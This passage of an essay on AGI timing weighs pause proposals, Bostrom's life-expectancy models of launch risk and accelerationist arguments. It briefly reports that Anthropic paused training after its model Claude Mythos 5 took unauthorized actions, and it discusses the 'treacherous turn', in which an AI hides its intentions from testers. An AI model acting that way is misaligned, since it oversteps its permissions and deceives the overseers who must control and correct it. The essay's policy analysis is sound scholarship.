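Inventors usually don't have to prove that their work is safe before they go ahead, but that doesn't show that AGI developers should be treated the same way. The custom is reasonable when a failed project mostly hurts the people who attempted it. When the harm would fall on others, governments often put the burden of proof on the inventor, which is why drug companies have to run trials before they sell a drug. Grace thinks AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. She adds that when the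 median researcher in a survey gives the field a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, nobody can responsibly be very sure of their own judgment that it is safe.

Readers of the dialogue also argued about who bore the burden of proof. One commenter said it lay with the people who called AGI dangerous, because they had no real argument. Another replied, citing the title of a LessWrong essay, that people are entitled to arguments but not to one particular proof, and added that publishing an exact description of an AI that turns everything into paperclips would be dangerous. The skeptic called this a "dog ate my homework" excuse, and it does sound like one. But Goertzel could not meet a strict standard either, since by his own account he could show only that a benevolent OpenCog was plausible, so in 2012 either side would have lost if it had been required to prove its case.

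Asking each side to estimate the quantity its case depends on makes more sense than demanding proof. A developer who wants to launch should have to show that the transition risk has fallen to the level where waiting stops being worthwhile, which was 1% in the quieter of the earlier examples and 9% in the more dangerous one. People who want more delay should have to show that safety work is still cutting the risk fast enough to justify the extra time. The developer's burden is heavier in one respect, because a country can end a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse a fatal launch.

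### What calls for a pause have achieved

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The proposed ban resembles the rule Goertzel objected to in 2010, although consensus is a lower standard than proof and the ban would not cover less powerful AI.

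In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing automated AI development, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown. They said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is also why Goertzel and Pitt expected bans to fail.

Developers have since stopped some work voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. These pauses followed evidence of a problem, and Goertzel had accepted in 2010 that experiments with early AGIs might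 show that people should stop.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment before going ahead. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

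The AI Futures Project estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project expects the longer wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and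 a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would continue using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

On the earlier example's figures, a delay of two or three days lowers the transition risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and a delay of 126 days by about 0.7 points. Anthropic may gain more than this from its six weeks, because it intends to spend them on security and alignment work that could make the next model safer whether or not AGI is delayed. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, two or three extra days of waiting add less than one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe from some other source.

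Others wanted a much greater slowdown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's approach to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After seeing Amodei's figures for how much Anthropic would slow down, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. It would resume only when people know with high confidence how to build dangerous AI safely, or if China seems determined to race regardless.

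Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In the passage Lifland quotes, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He does not mention nanotechnology, pandemics or any other danger that might arise during a pause.

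## Counting the lives of people now alive

Amodei rejected a full pause partly because he expected AI to bring great benefits. In 2010, Goertzel was thinking of a medical benefit when he compared refusing to build AGI to killing his grandmother. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. If AGI could have saved them, they die because of the delay.

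Waiting ten years would lead to about 620 million deaths even in a world with no danger of catastrophe, so these deaths are not evidence that delay raises catastrophic risk. Delay could also raise the risk of extinction without causing any ordinary deaths. This would happen in a world where nobody ages or falls ill, but somebody might one day build a weapon that kills everyone and AGI would prevent it.

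Launching a dangerous AGI early might give people now alive longer lives on average while making extinction more likely. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends largely on whether people who do not exist yet count morally.

### If future people count

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could let the reachable part of the universe support a vast number of happy lives, and that each year of delay in developing it loses some of them. He thought this loss extremely large, but he still concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible whoever enjoys it, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

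Suppose, for illustration, that people could fill the reachable universe for a billion years. Starting 1,000 years late would lose a millionth of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. A delay of 1,000 years is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, and a cut of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Later writers have mostly kept this part of the argument. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, people typically use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, not the loss from expanding late.

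On this view, ordinary deaths during a delay are a real loss, but a tiny one compared with the future at stake. Other dangers still matter, since a pandemic could also end that future. People who hold the view should therefore launch AGI on the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival, calculated with the earlier survival formula.

### If only living people count

On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count. Bostrom discussed this view in his 2014 book. According to a LessWrong summary, *Superintelligence 27*, he reasoned that it favors speed because people alive today are likely to die within the next century and advanced technology might save them. In February 2026 he worked out the view's consequences in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

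Bostrom objected to the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, while people will still die if superintelligence is never built. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He preferred to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

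His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

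(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The limit on acceptable risk is high almost entirely because the assumed gain from a successful launch is so large. The inequality leaves out the other dangers that worried Goertzel, so the limit would be the same in a world without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would fall well within the limit, although it would be far more dangerous to humanity than anything on Ord's list. The calculation therefore supports the claim that living people might gain on average by accepting much more catastrophic risk, but it does not support the claim that delay raises that risk.

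### How long living people should wait

People do not have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets them wait while safety work continues. Everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years, and a 0.07% chance afterwards. Let d be the first of these rates, a the second, and r the rate at which safety work cuts the transition risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the transition risk has fallen to

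(d − a) / (d + r).

This rule has almost the same form as the rule for humanity's survival, h/(h + s), with ordinary death in place of the background risk. Ordinary death is much more likely than a global catastrophe, so the recommended launch comes much sooner. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, launch is recommended once the risk has fallen to 19%, compared with 1% under the survival rule when the background risk is 0.1% a year. The table compares the two rules under these assumptions.

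| Chance that an AGI launched today kills everyone | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for living people's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | none |
| 20% | 30 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 39 years | 9 years |
| 80% | 44 years | 14 years |
| 95% | 46 years | 16 years |

Bostrom also varied the speed of safety work. The best wait is short if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur at intermediate speeds, and only when the initial risk is very high. For an AGI with a 95% chance of killing everyone, the best wait is about one year if safety work removes 99% of the risk annually, 16 years if it removes 10%, and 31 years if it removes 1%. (Bostrom's table gives 14 years for the last of these, an error that a reader found by rerunning his formula.) If safety work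 achieves nothing, launching at once is best, even at a 95% risk.

Existential risks other than AI barely affect these results, because Ord's estimate of them, about 0.09% a year, is less than a twenty-fifth of the 2.5% annual risk of death from all causes that Bostrom uses.

The 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, because it is the same for everyone in every year. Among 8 billion people, it implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies.

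Suppose the transition risk is 20% and a year of safety work cuts it to 18%. Waiting that year saves 160 million people on average, which is 2% of 8 billion. It loses the 62 million who die during the year, or about 50 million after subtracting the fifth of them whom a failed launch would have killed anyway. Waiting is clearly better, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. With realistic death rates, the best wait in this case is about ten years rather than eight months, and the risk at launch is about 7%.

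### Valuing a very long life

The simple model treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Many people would disagree. They may care less about years in the distant future, or think the first extra decade is worth more than the hundredth.

If people discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and the 1,400-year life is worth only about 1.8 times the 40-year one. People choosing between launching now and never would then accept at most a 44% chance of death, down from 97% without discounting. Discounting also lengthens the best waits. If an AGI launched today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, in the simple model it is best to launch at once, but with discounting the best wait is 29 years.

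Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. But the effect is limited, because people want to live to see that future, however good it is. They should still wait if the risk is high and falling quickly enough. With the 3% discount rate and safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34%.

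To allow for diminishing returns, he borrowed a formula from health economics that reflects how people value extra years of life. He pointed out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When this caution is added to the other two adjustments, the highest risk at which launching is still better than never launching falls to about 61%. The best wait becomes about a year for an AGI with a 20% chance of killing everyone if launched today, and about eight years for one with a 50% chance, so people would still launch when the chance of killing everyone was about one in five.

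### Who gains from haste

The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want it sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch. A young and comfortable person has more reason to wait.

His assumptions imply an even sharper contrast than he describes. He supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old already has that rate, so launching a year earlier adds nothing to their life expectancy, and any reduction in the transition risk justifies waiting a year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk has fallen to about 32%.

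Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, and Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch. He finds that people in poor countries have less time to wait, because their average remaining life expectancy is lower than in rich countries even though their populations are younger.

On the "full cup" view of fairness, about 70 years is a full life and people gain little by living longer. This view would favor delay, because the old have already had their share and a failed launch would deprive the young of theirs. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a survey of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

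All of this assumes that everyone would get the treatment. A reader in the LessWrong thread about the paper considered a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking for that gain. Bostrom's models include only success and death, but another reader feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

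### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The simple model assumes that safety work proceeds at a steady pace, but Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists. Researchers can then examine the AGI itself instead of only weaker systems, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He supposes, for example, that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is then to pause for between a few months and a few years after AGI becomes possible, before anyone fully deploys it.

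If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should often hurry, so that the period of fast learning starts sooner. Bostrom summed up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Goertzel's plan to learn about safety from real systems, except that Goertzel wanted to start with toddler-level AGIs.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, following this advice gives living people longer lives on average but raises the total risk of extinction by about nine percentage points. AGI is ten years away, safety work in the meantime cuts the risk by 5% a year, and an AGI launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If people could have AGI immediately, the plan Bostrom finds best is to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Calculated from his figures, the risk at launch would be about 26%. If they waited the ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years,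 it would be about 16%. On Ord's estimate, the extra years would add less than one percentage point of existential risk from other sources.

The advice also depends on the burst of progress, whose size is a guess, and on the AGI doing no harm while researchers study it. Gan's model of a laboratory assumes instead that running a dangerous system is itself a risk. Somebody also has to carry out the pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today is only a few months, while many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year.

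### Badly made pauses

Bostrom warns that a badly timed or badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into the military, with more secrecy and more interest in weapons. A government might need a powerful system of control to enforce a pause, and that system might outlast the pause. He also repeats two worries that Goertzel and Pitt raised in 2012, that research will move to less scrupulous places and that unused computing power will pile up.

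He lists fourteen such dangers. Goertzel's worry about other technologies takes up part of one of them.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Leaders might put off the launch again and again, as people often do with unpleasant moments. Even leaders who don't procrastinate might never launch if they are always healthy, middle-aged people who would personally gain from waiting another few decades, because each generation of them could have good reasons to postpone.

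Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. One reader answered that most of them describe pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a pause well, not to go faster. This is a fair point, but someone choosing whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the pause that politicians would probably produce. A plan to rush to AGI and then stop briefly could also go wrong, most obviously if nobody stops.

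### The 97% figure

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, predicted that people would carelessly quote the paper's surgery comparison and slogan as reasons to speed up AI development, then defend only its narrow calculation when anyone objected. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that he had no particular talent for keeping to a message.

Another reader restated the 97% result. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, and the reader thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

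Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say the model shows such a risk to be acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, and his later models include factors it leaves out. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. The clarification is reasonable, but his own wording encouraged the misreading. He titled the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in the abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

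### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit also objected that, besides years of healthy life, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had discussed families in the paper and thought their preferences roughly cancel out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He admitted that he had not dealt with the wish for the world to continue. He had also planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk, but he left it for future work that, he wrote, "might never get done".

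Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the paper's person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom they kill to avoid it, and called that outlook "deeply sociopathic". He argued that living people care about humanity's future, so an analysis that ignores it does not describe their interests. He also thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality.

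The point about earlier generations is partly wrong, because the simplest model favors the gamble only when the chance of success is above about 3%. Calling person-affecting views selfish is also unfair to people who hold them out of concern for others, such as a wish to save 8 billion strangers from disease. But Habryka is right that wanting to help living people is different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct after they die.

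Bostrom said he regarded the view as one part of a more complicated ethics, not as his final opinion, and wanted to know what it implies by itself. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A commenter who agreed with him cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

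But hurrying is no longer the best choice if living people care even modestly about the future. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to benefit future generations. If AGI launched today had a 20% chance of causing extinction, and safety work cut that risk by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case the reader tried, the best delay grew by at least four years.

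### Consent

A patient decides whether to have an operation, and only the patient dies if it goes wrong. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's comparison with an operation hands the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's years of life. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are not very legitimate, so he thought it useful to know which way to nudge them.

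This does not resolve the moral difficulty that a failed launch would kill people who refused the risk along with those who accepted it, as well as children too young to be asked. Several readers doubted that most people want much longer lives. One observed that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority and tend to regard the wish for it as a vanity of the very rich. Others wanted researchers to pursue longer lives by safer means, such as ordinary medicine or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress in these areas would justify a longer wait for AGI, as his models also show, but he thought that research on aging had been slow. He did not estimate how likely a breakthrough is without AGI, although his recommended dates depend on that likelihood.

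In *full speed ahead*, Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this and feared that AI would kill him before he reached 65. A man of his age has perhaps 25 years left, so by Bostrom's simplest test he should accept a risk of up to 98%.

Bostrom would dispute the label, because he recommends a pause before full deployment and says his models support no particular policy. Still, in the scenario where AGI is ten years away, his plan brings the launch forward by almost nine years and includes a pause of just over a year.

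## How later advocates of speed reused the argument

Accelerationism, Häggström's label for Bostrom's paper, is the position that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it down for safety. Goertzel has continued to argue for speed since 2015, and many others have joined him with similar arguments. Most kept only part of what he wrote in 2010. Some counted the people who would die of disease during a delay but left out extinction. Some also put the danger from AI close to zero, which Goertzel never did.

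### Goertzel's review of Bostrom's book

Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in an essay of the same name. The essay appeared in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that has also reprinted Goertzel's 2010 post.

He granted much of the case for worry. He agreed that superintelligence is very probably possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, and that people would find a superintelligence's behavior very hard to predict. He also agreed that an AGI that starts with friendly goals and can freely rewrite itself will probably end up with different goals. He only partly accepted that its later goals would have little to do with human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that it would then quite likely end the human race.

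The review also comes close to stating the conclusion missing from his 2010 post. Goertzel wrote that he would probably live to enjoy a beneficent AGI in 2030 but not one in 2300, while for humanity the difference might matter little. But he added that one could argue humanity's survival depends on help from very smart AGIs. In that case, the existential risk from AGI "may be more than balanced" by its help in avoiding human-made disasters over the next decades or century. This argument compares only catastrophic risks, leaving out the deaths from old age that he had included before.

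He now worried more about biology than nanotechnology. Wind, rain and sun had so far made biological weapons hard to spread, but synthetic biology might overcome those obstacles, and nobody knew whether defenses would keep up. He would have been much more surprised to see a molecular assembler the following year than an AGI. But he would not have been "tremendously shocked" if an obscure laboratory had found a way to make unusually robust pathogens.

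Goertzel complained that Bostrom had paid too little attention to AGI's power to protect people from such threats. This is only partly fair, since Bostrom had doubted the argument because the risk from superintelligence may fall while people prepare for it. But Goertzel saw that they disagreed about the odds. Someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, and that other technologies pose little danger that AGI could remove, will want to slow AGI down. Goertzel thought the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons were "pretty high". He accused Bostrom of moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification, but gave no figures for his own estimates.

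He also thought Bill Joy's idea of halting all the dangerous technologies would take a global police state and probably fail even then. He saw "quite dubious value" in halting only AGI, or only nanotechnology, because people can also use each technology to defend against the others. But that is as much a reason to keep working on vaccines during an AGI pause as it is a reason not to pause.

In 2010 he had not addressed the worry that an AI might behave well only because it was weak, then turn on people once it was strong. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". Now he saw no reason to think it was especially likely, and he suggested studying it in AIs below human level. Such experiments could show which conditions make deception more common, but they would reveal least about an AI that deceives its testers well, because it would look honest.

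Goertzel's attitude to proof changed the most. In 2010 he doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. By 2015 he no longer wanted a guarantee that an AGI would always keep its original goals. Following the researcher David Weinbaum, he had come to see intelligence as "open-ended", meaning that an intelligent system revises its goals as it grows. Children develop by becoming interested in different things, and an AGI that could only pursue its original goals would never develop.

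If Goertzel is right, people who demand proof are asking for the wrong kind of AGI. But the idea also undermines his AGI Nanny, which he recommended again in the same review, because a mind that outgrows its goals would be an unreliable guard. In 2011 he had expected the Nanny to keep its goals for two centuries.

Goertzel returned to the subject in May 2024 with "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept", a response to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple and colleagues. A month later he discussed provable safety with Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that paper. According to Hiller's *Guaranteed Safe AI Systems* (2024), Goertzel thought the hardware and software might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and would be hard to introduce in a decentralized industry. Omohundro answered that AI was getting better at proving theorems, and that secure systems might become cheaper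 than insecure ones because they have fewer bugs. An objection about cost is weaker than the original premise, because if a proof is expensive but possible, demanding one delays AGI only until somebody pays for it.

### Goertzel and the pause letter

Goertzel did not sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued that AGI might save humanity from extinction by engineering vaccines against bioweapons, shields against meteors or technologies against climate change, and that humanity might die out for lack of AGI. He thought such scenarios "at least as likely" as those in which AGI causes extinction.

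Even if this is true, it does not show that a pause is a mistake. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of dying out within a century without AGI, and an AGI launched today would also have a 5% chance of killing everyone. A six-month delay would then add about 0.03 percentage points of background risk. If safety work during the delay cut the danger from AGI by 10% a year, it would remove about 0.25 points of risk, roughly ten times as much. The delay would be worthwhile as long as safety work removed more than about 1% of the danger each year.

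Goertzel also argued that the pause would not stop AGI. He was sure that large language models such as GPT-4 could not become AGI, though they might be useful parts of an AGI. He thought a pause in training them might bring AGI closer if their engineers moved to better designs. In that case the pause would hardly delay the rescue he hoped for. He expected that such models could not carry out long chains of original reasoning without fundamental changes, but systems built on them have since proved major theorems.

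Goertzel's treatment of chemical weapons fits badly with the premise that other dangers are growing. Researchers had used AI drug-discovery software to suggest 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Goertzel was not alarmed, because he thought terrorists lack materials more than ideas, and any company they hired to make the chemicals would probably recognize them and refuse. (He also thought the researchers had used ChatGPT, which did not yet exist.) The better these ordinary safeguards work, the less humanity needs an AGI to protect it. He added that an AGI could invent much worse weapons.

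In the essay, Goertzel also noted that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases of aging. He quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who put the chance that people will die at perhaps 10% if we build AGI and 100% if we don't. Bostrom made the same point when he replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Bach's 10% is the chance that everyone dies early and together, whereas his 100% is the chance that each person dies eventually, so comparing the two directly ignores future generations.

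To decide such questions, the essay used the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which calls for taking into account what is lost through restrictions and missed opportunities, and for protecting the freedom to experiment. Goertzel accepted bans on clear and immediate threats, such as a 3D printer sold for making cheap bombs out of kitchen ingredients, but not on technologies that might eventually lead to something dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want a pause. The letter called for developers to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, not to prove it, so the impossibility of a mathematical proof did not rebut the letter.

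Goertzel also worried that China could easily overtake the United States during a pause. He quoted the programmer Eric Raymond, who predicted that a moratorium would leave the most powerful AIs with "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers". Goertzel was applying to rival countries a concern he had earlier raised about careless builders.

### Ng, LeCun and Andreessen

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a much shorter case on Twitter in 2023. He listed the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid as existential risks to large parts of humanity. He wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution, so people who want humanity to survive and thrive for the next thousand years should speed it up. He kept the premise that AI reduces other dangers but did not mention any danger from AI itself.

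Ng's list is closer to Moravec's 1988 examples, a deadly virus and an asteroid, than to the dangers Goertzel raised in 2010, and it gives less reason to hurry. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at one in a million. The large risk on the list is an engineered pandemic, which AI might also make more likely. Ng was writing about AI in general, and much of the help he had in mind, such as designing vaccines, does not require AGI. A rule that delayed only AGI would leave that help available.

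Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the danger from AI near zero. In 2023 he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it premature to discuss making it safe before anybody had a basic design for even a dog-level AI. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of his podcast about AI risk, Liron Shapira gives "less than 0.01%" as the sort of estimate LeCun offers.

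Anyone who accepts LeCun's estimate of the risk from AGI needs little else to conclude that people should hurry. If the other risks are as large as Ord estimates and safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, people should launch AGI once that risk falls to roughly 1%, and LeCun's estimate is far below that. But the lack of a design for AGI is a poor reason for so low an estimate, because without a design people don't know what the eventual system will be like.

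The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". He kept only one of Goertzel's three complaints about delay, the one about deaths from disease, and made it a harsher accusation. He did not weigh these deaths against a risk of extinction. In an essay that June, he had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and wants nothing.

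A reply to Andreessen in Fortune (2023) asked who actually wanted to hold back medical and scientific AI, and whether the people AI might kill should count too. A writer at 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman. The first question is fair, since the pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But those systems can help medical researchers too, so during a long pause some people would probably die who could have been saved. The second question is harder for Andreessen to answer, because if people who delay AI are responsible for every death it would have prevented, then people who hurry it are also responsible for every death it causes.

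Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, who then led the US Senate, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his forum on AI later that month.

### Effective accelerationism

Vice's article on the manifesto linked it to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. The movement's influence is easy to document. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" in the manifesto includes Beff Jezos, the movement's best-known writer, but not Goertzel. Beff Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer-chip company.

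The e/acc movement's principles differ from Goertzel's in a way that affects what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2022 statement of them, Verdon and a co-author wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. A reader who agrees might not regard machines replacing humans as a disaster. Goertzel also looks forward to minds far beyond the human kind, but he argues for AGI partly because he thinks it would keep humanity alive.

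In 2026 Verdon praised Bostrom for endorsing accelerationism and added that the greatest existential risk is deceleration, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). His second claim is close to the conclusion of the reconstructed argument, but Bostrom's paper does not support it, because he compared life expectancies, not extinction risks.

### Replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, Goertzel replied in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* with much the same argument he had made in 2010, as he noted. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI will not lead to extinction, but he still saw no good reason to expect that it would. He added that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

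He kept the complaint about careless builders but did not mention other dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology or engineered pathogens. He stressed the danger that frightened governments would drive AGI development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or put a small elite in control of it. This version of the argument fits better with his belief that halting AGI is "next to impossible", since a campaign that cannot stop AGI might still change who builds it.

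Goertzel also feared the period between early AGI and superintelligence, when automation might destroy jobs faster than new ones appear. He thought poor countries could not afford to support the unemployed, and he expected terrorism and fascist crackdowns to follow. That danger comes from AI progress, so faster progress would bring it sooner and give governments less time to prepare.

One reader objected that Goertzel had misdescribed the book by writing that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a beneficial AGI as impossible. They claim only that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, which does not rule out a safe one built some other way.

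Another reader, who had already published his own review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), commented that he mostly agreed with Goertzel. Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity* lists Goertzel as Mindplex's chief scientist. The reviewer accepted that nobody can be sure a well-raised AGI will not become a psychopath, but his reason for building it anyway did not depend on comparing risks. He believed that giving birth to machine minds is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and he trusted the universe to provide for everyone.

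Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, replied to the book in an essay called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complained that people who worry about AI have no standard argument or single text for critics to answer, and treated the book as the closest thing to one. Goertzel had made a similar complaint fifteen years earlier, though they may not have got it from him. Showing that the case for doom rests on poor evidence removes a reason for delay, but does not show that delay makes a catastrophe more likely.

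### The argument in policy debates

Governments that favor speed have mostly given other reasons. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His reasons were jobs, growth and national power, and someone could accept them while believing that faster AI raises the risk of catastrophe.

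Häggström wrote that it gave him nightmares to think Bostrom's paper might have given politicians a more serious argument. He thought the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He proposed that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even he thought that requiring everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban, was asking too much.

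Häggström worried most about Amodei, who had ended an essay on the risks of AI with the words "We have no time to lose". He feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to go faster, but offered no evidence that it had. By the autumn Amodei was arguing that developers should slow down.

### Goertzel in 2026

Goertzel most recently made the argument in his debate with Shapira, who read part of the 2010 post back to him. Goertzel still said that developing beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. Without AGI, he expected nanotechnology, advanced bioweapons and "warlike people running major countries". He mentioned nuclear war over Taiwan, and weapons that scientists might invent with the help of later versions of ChatGPT.

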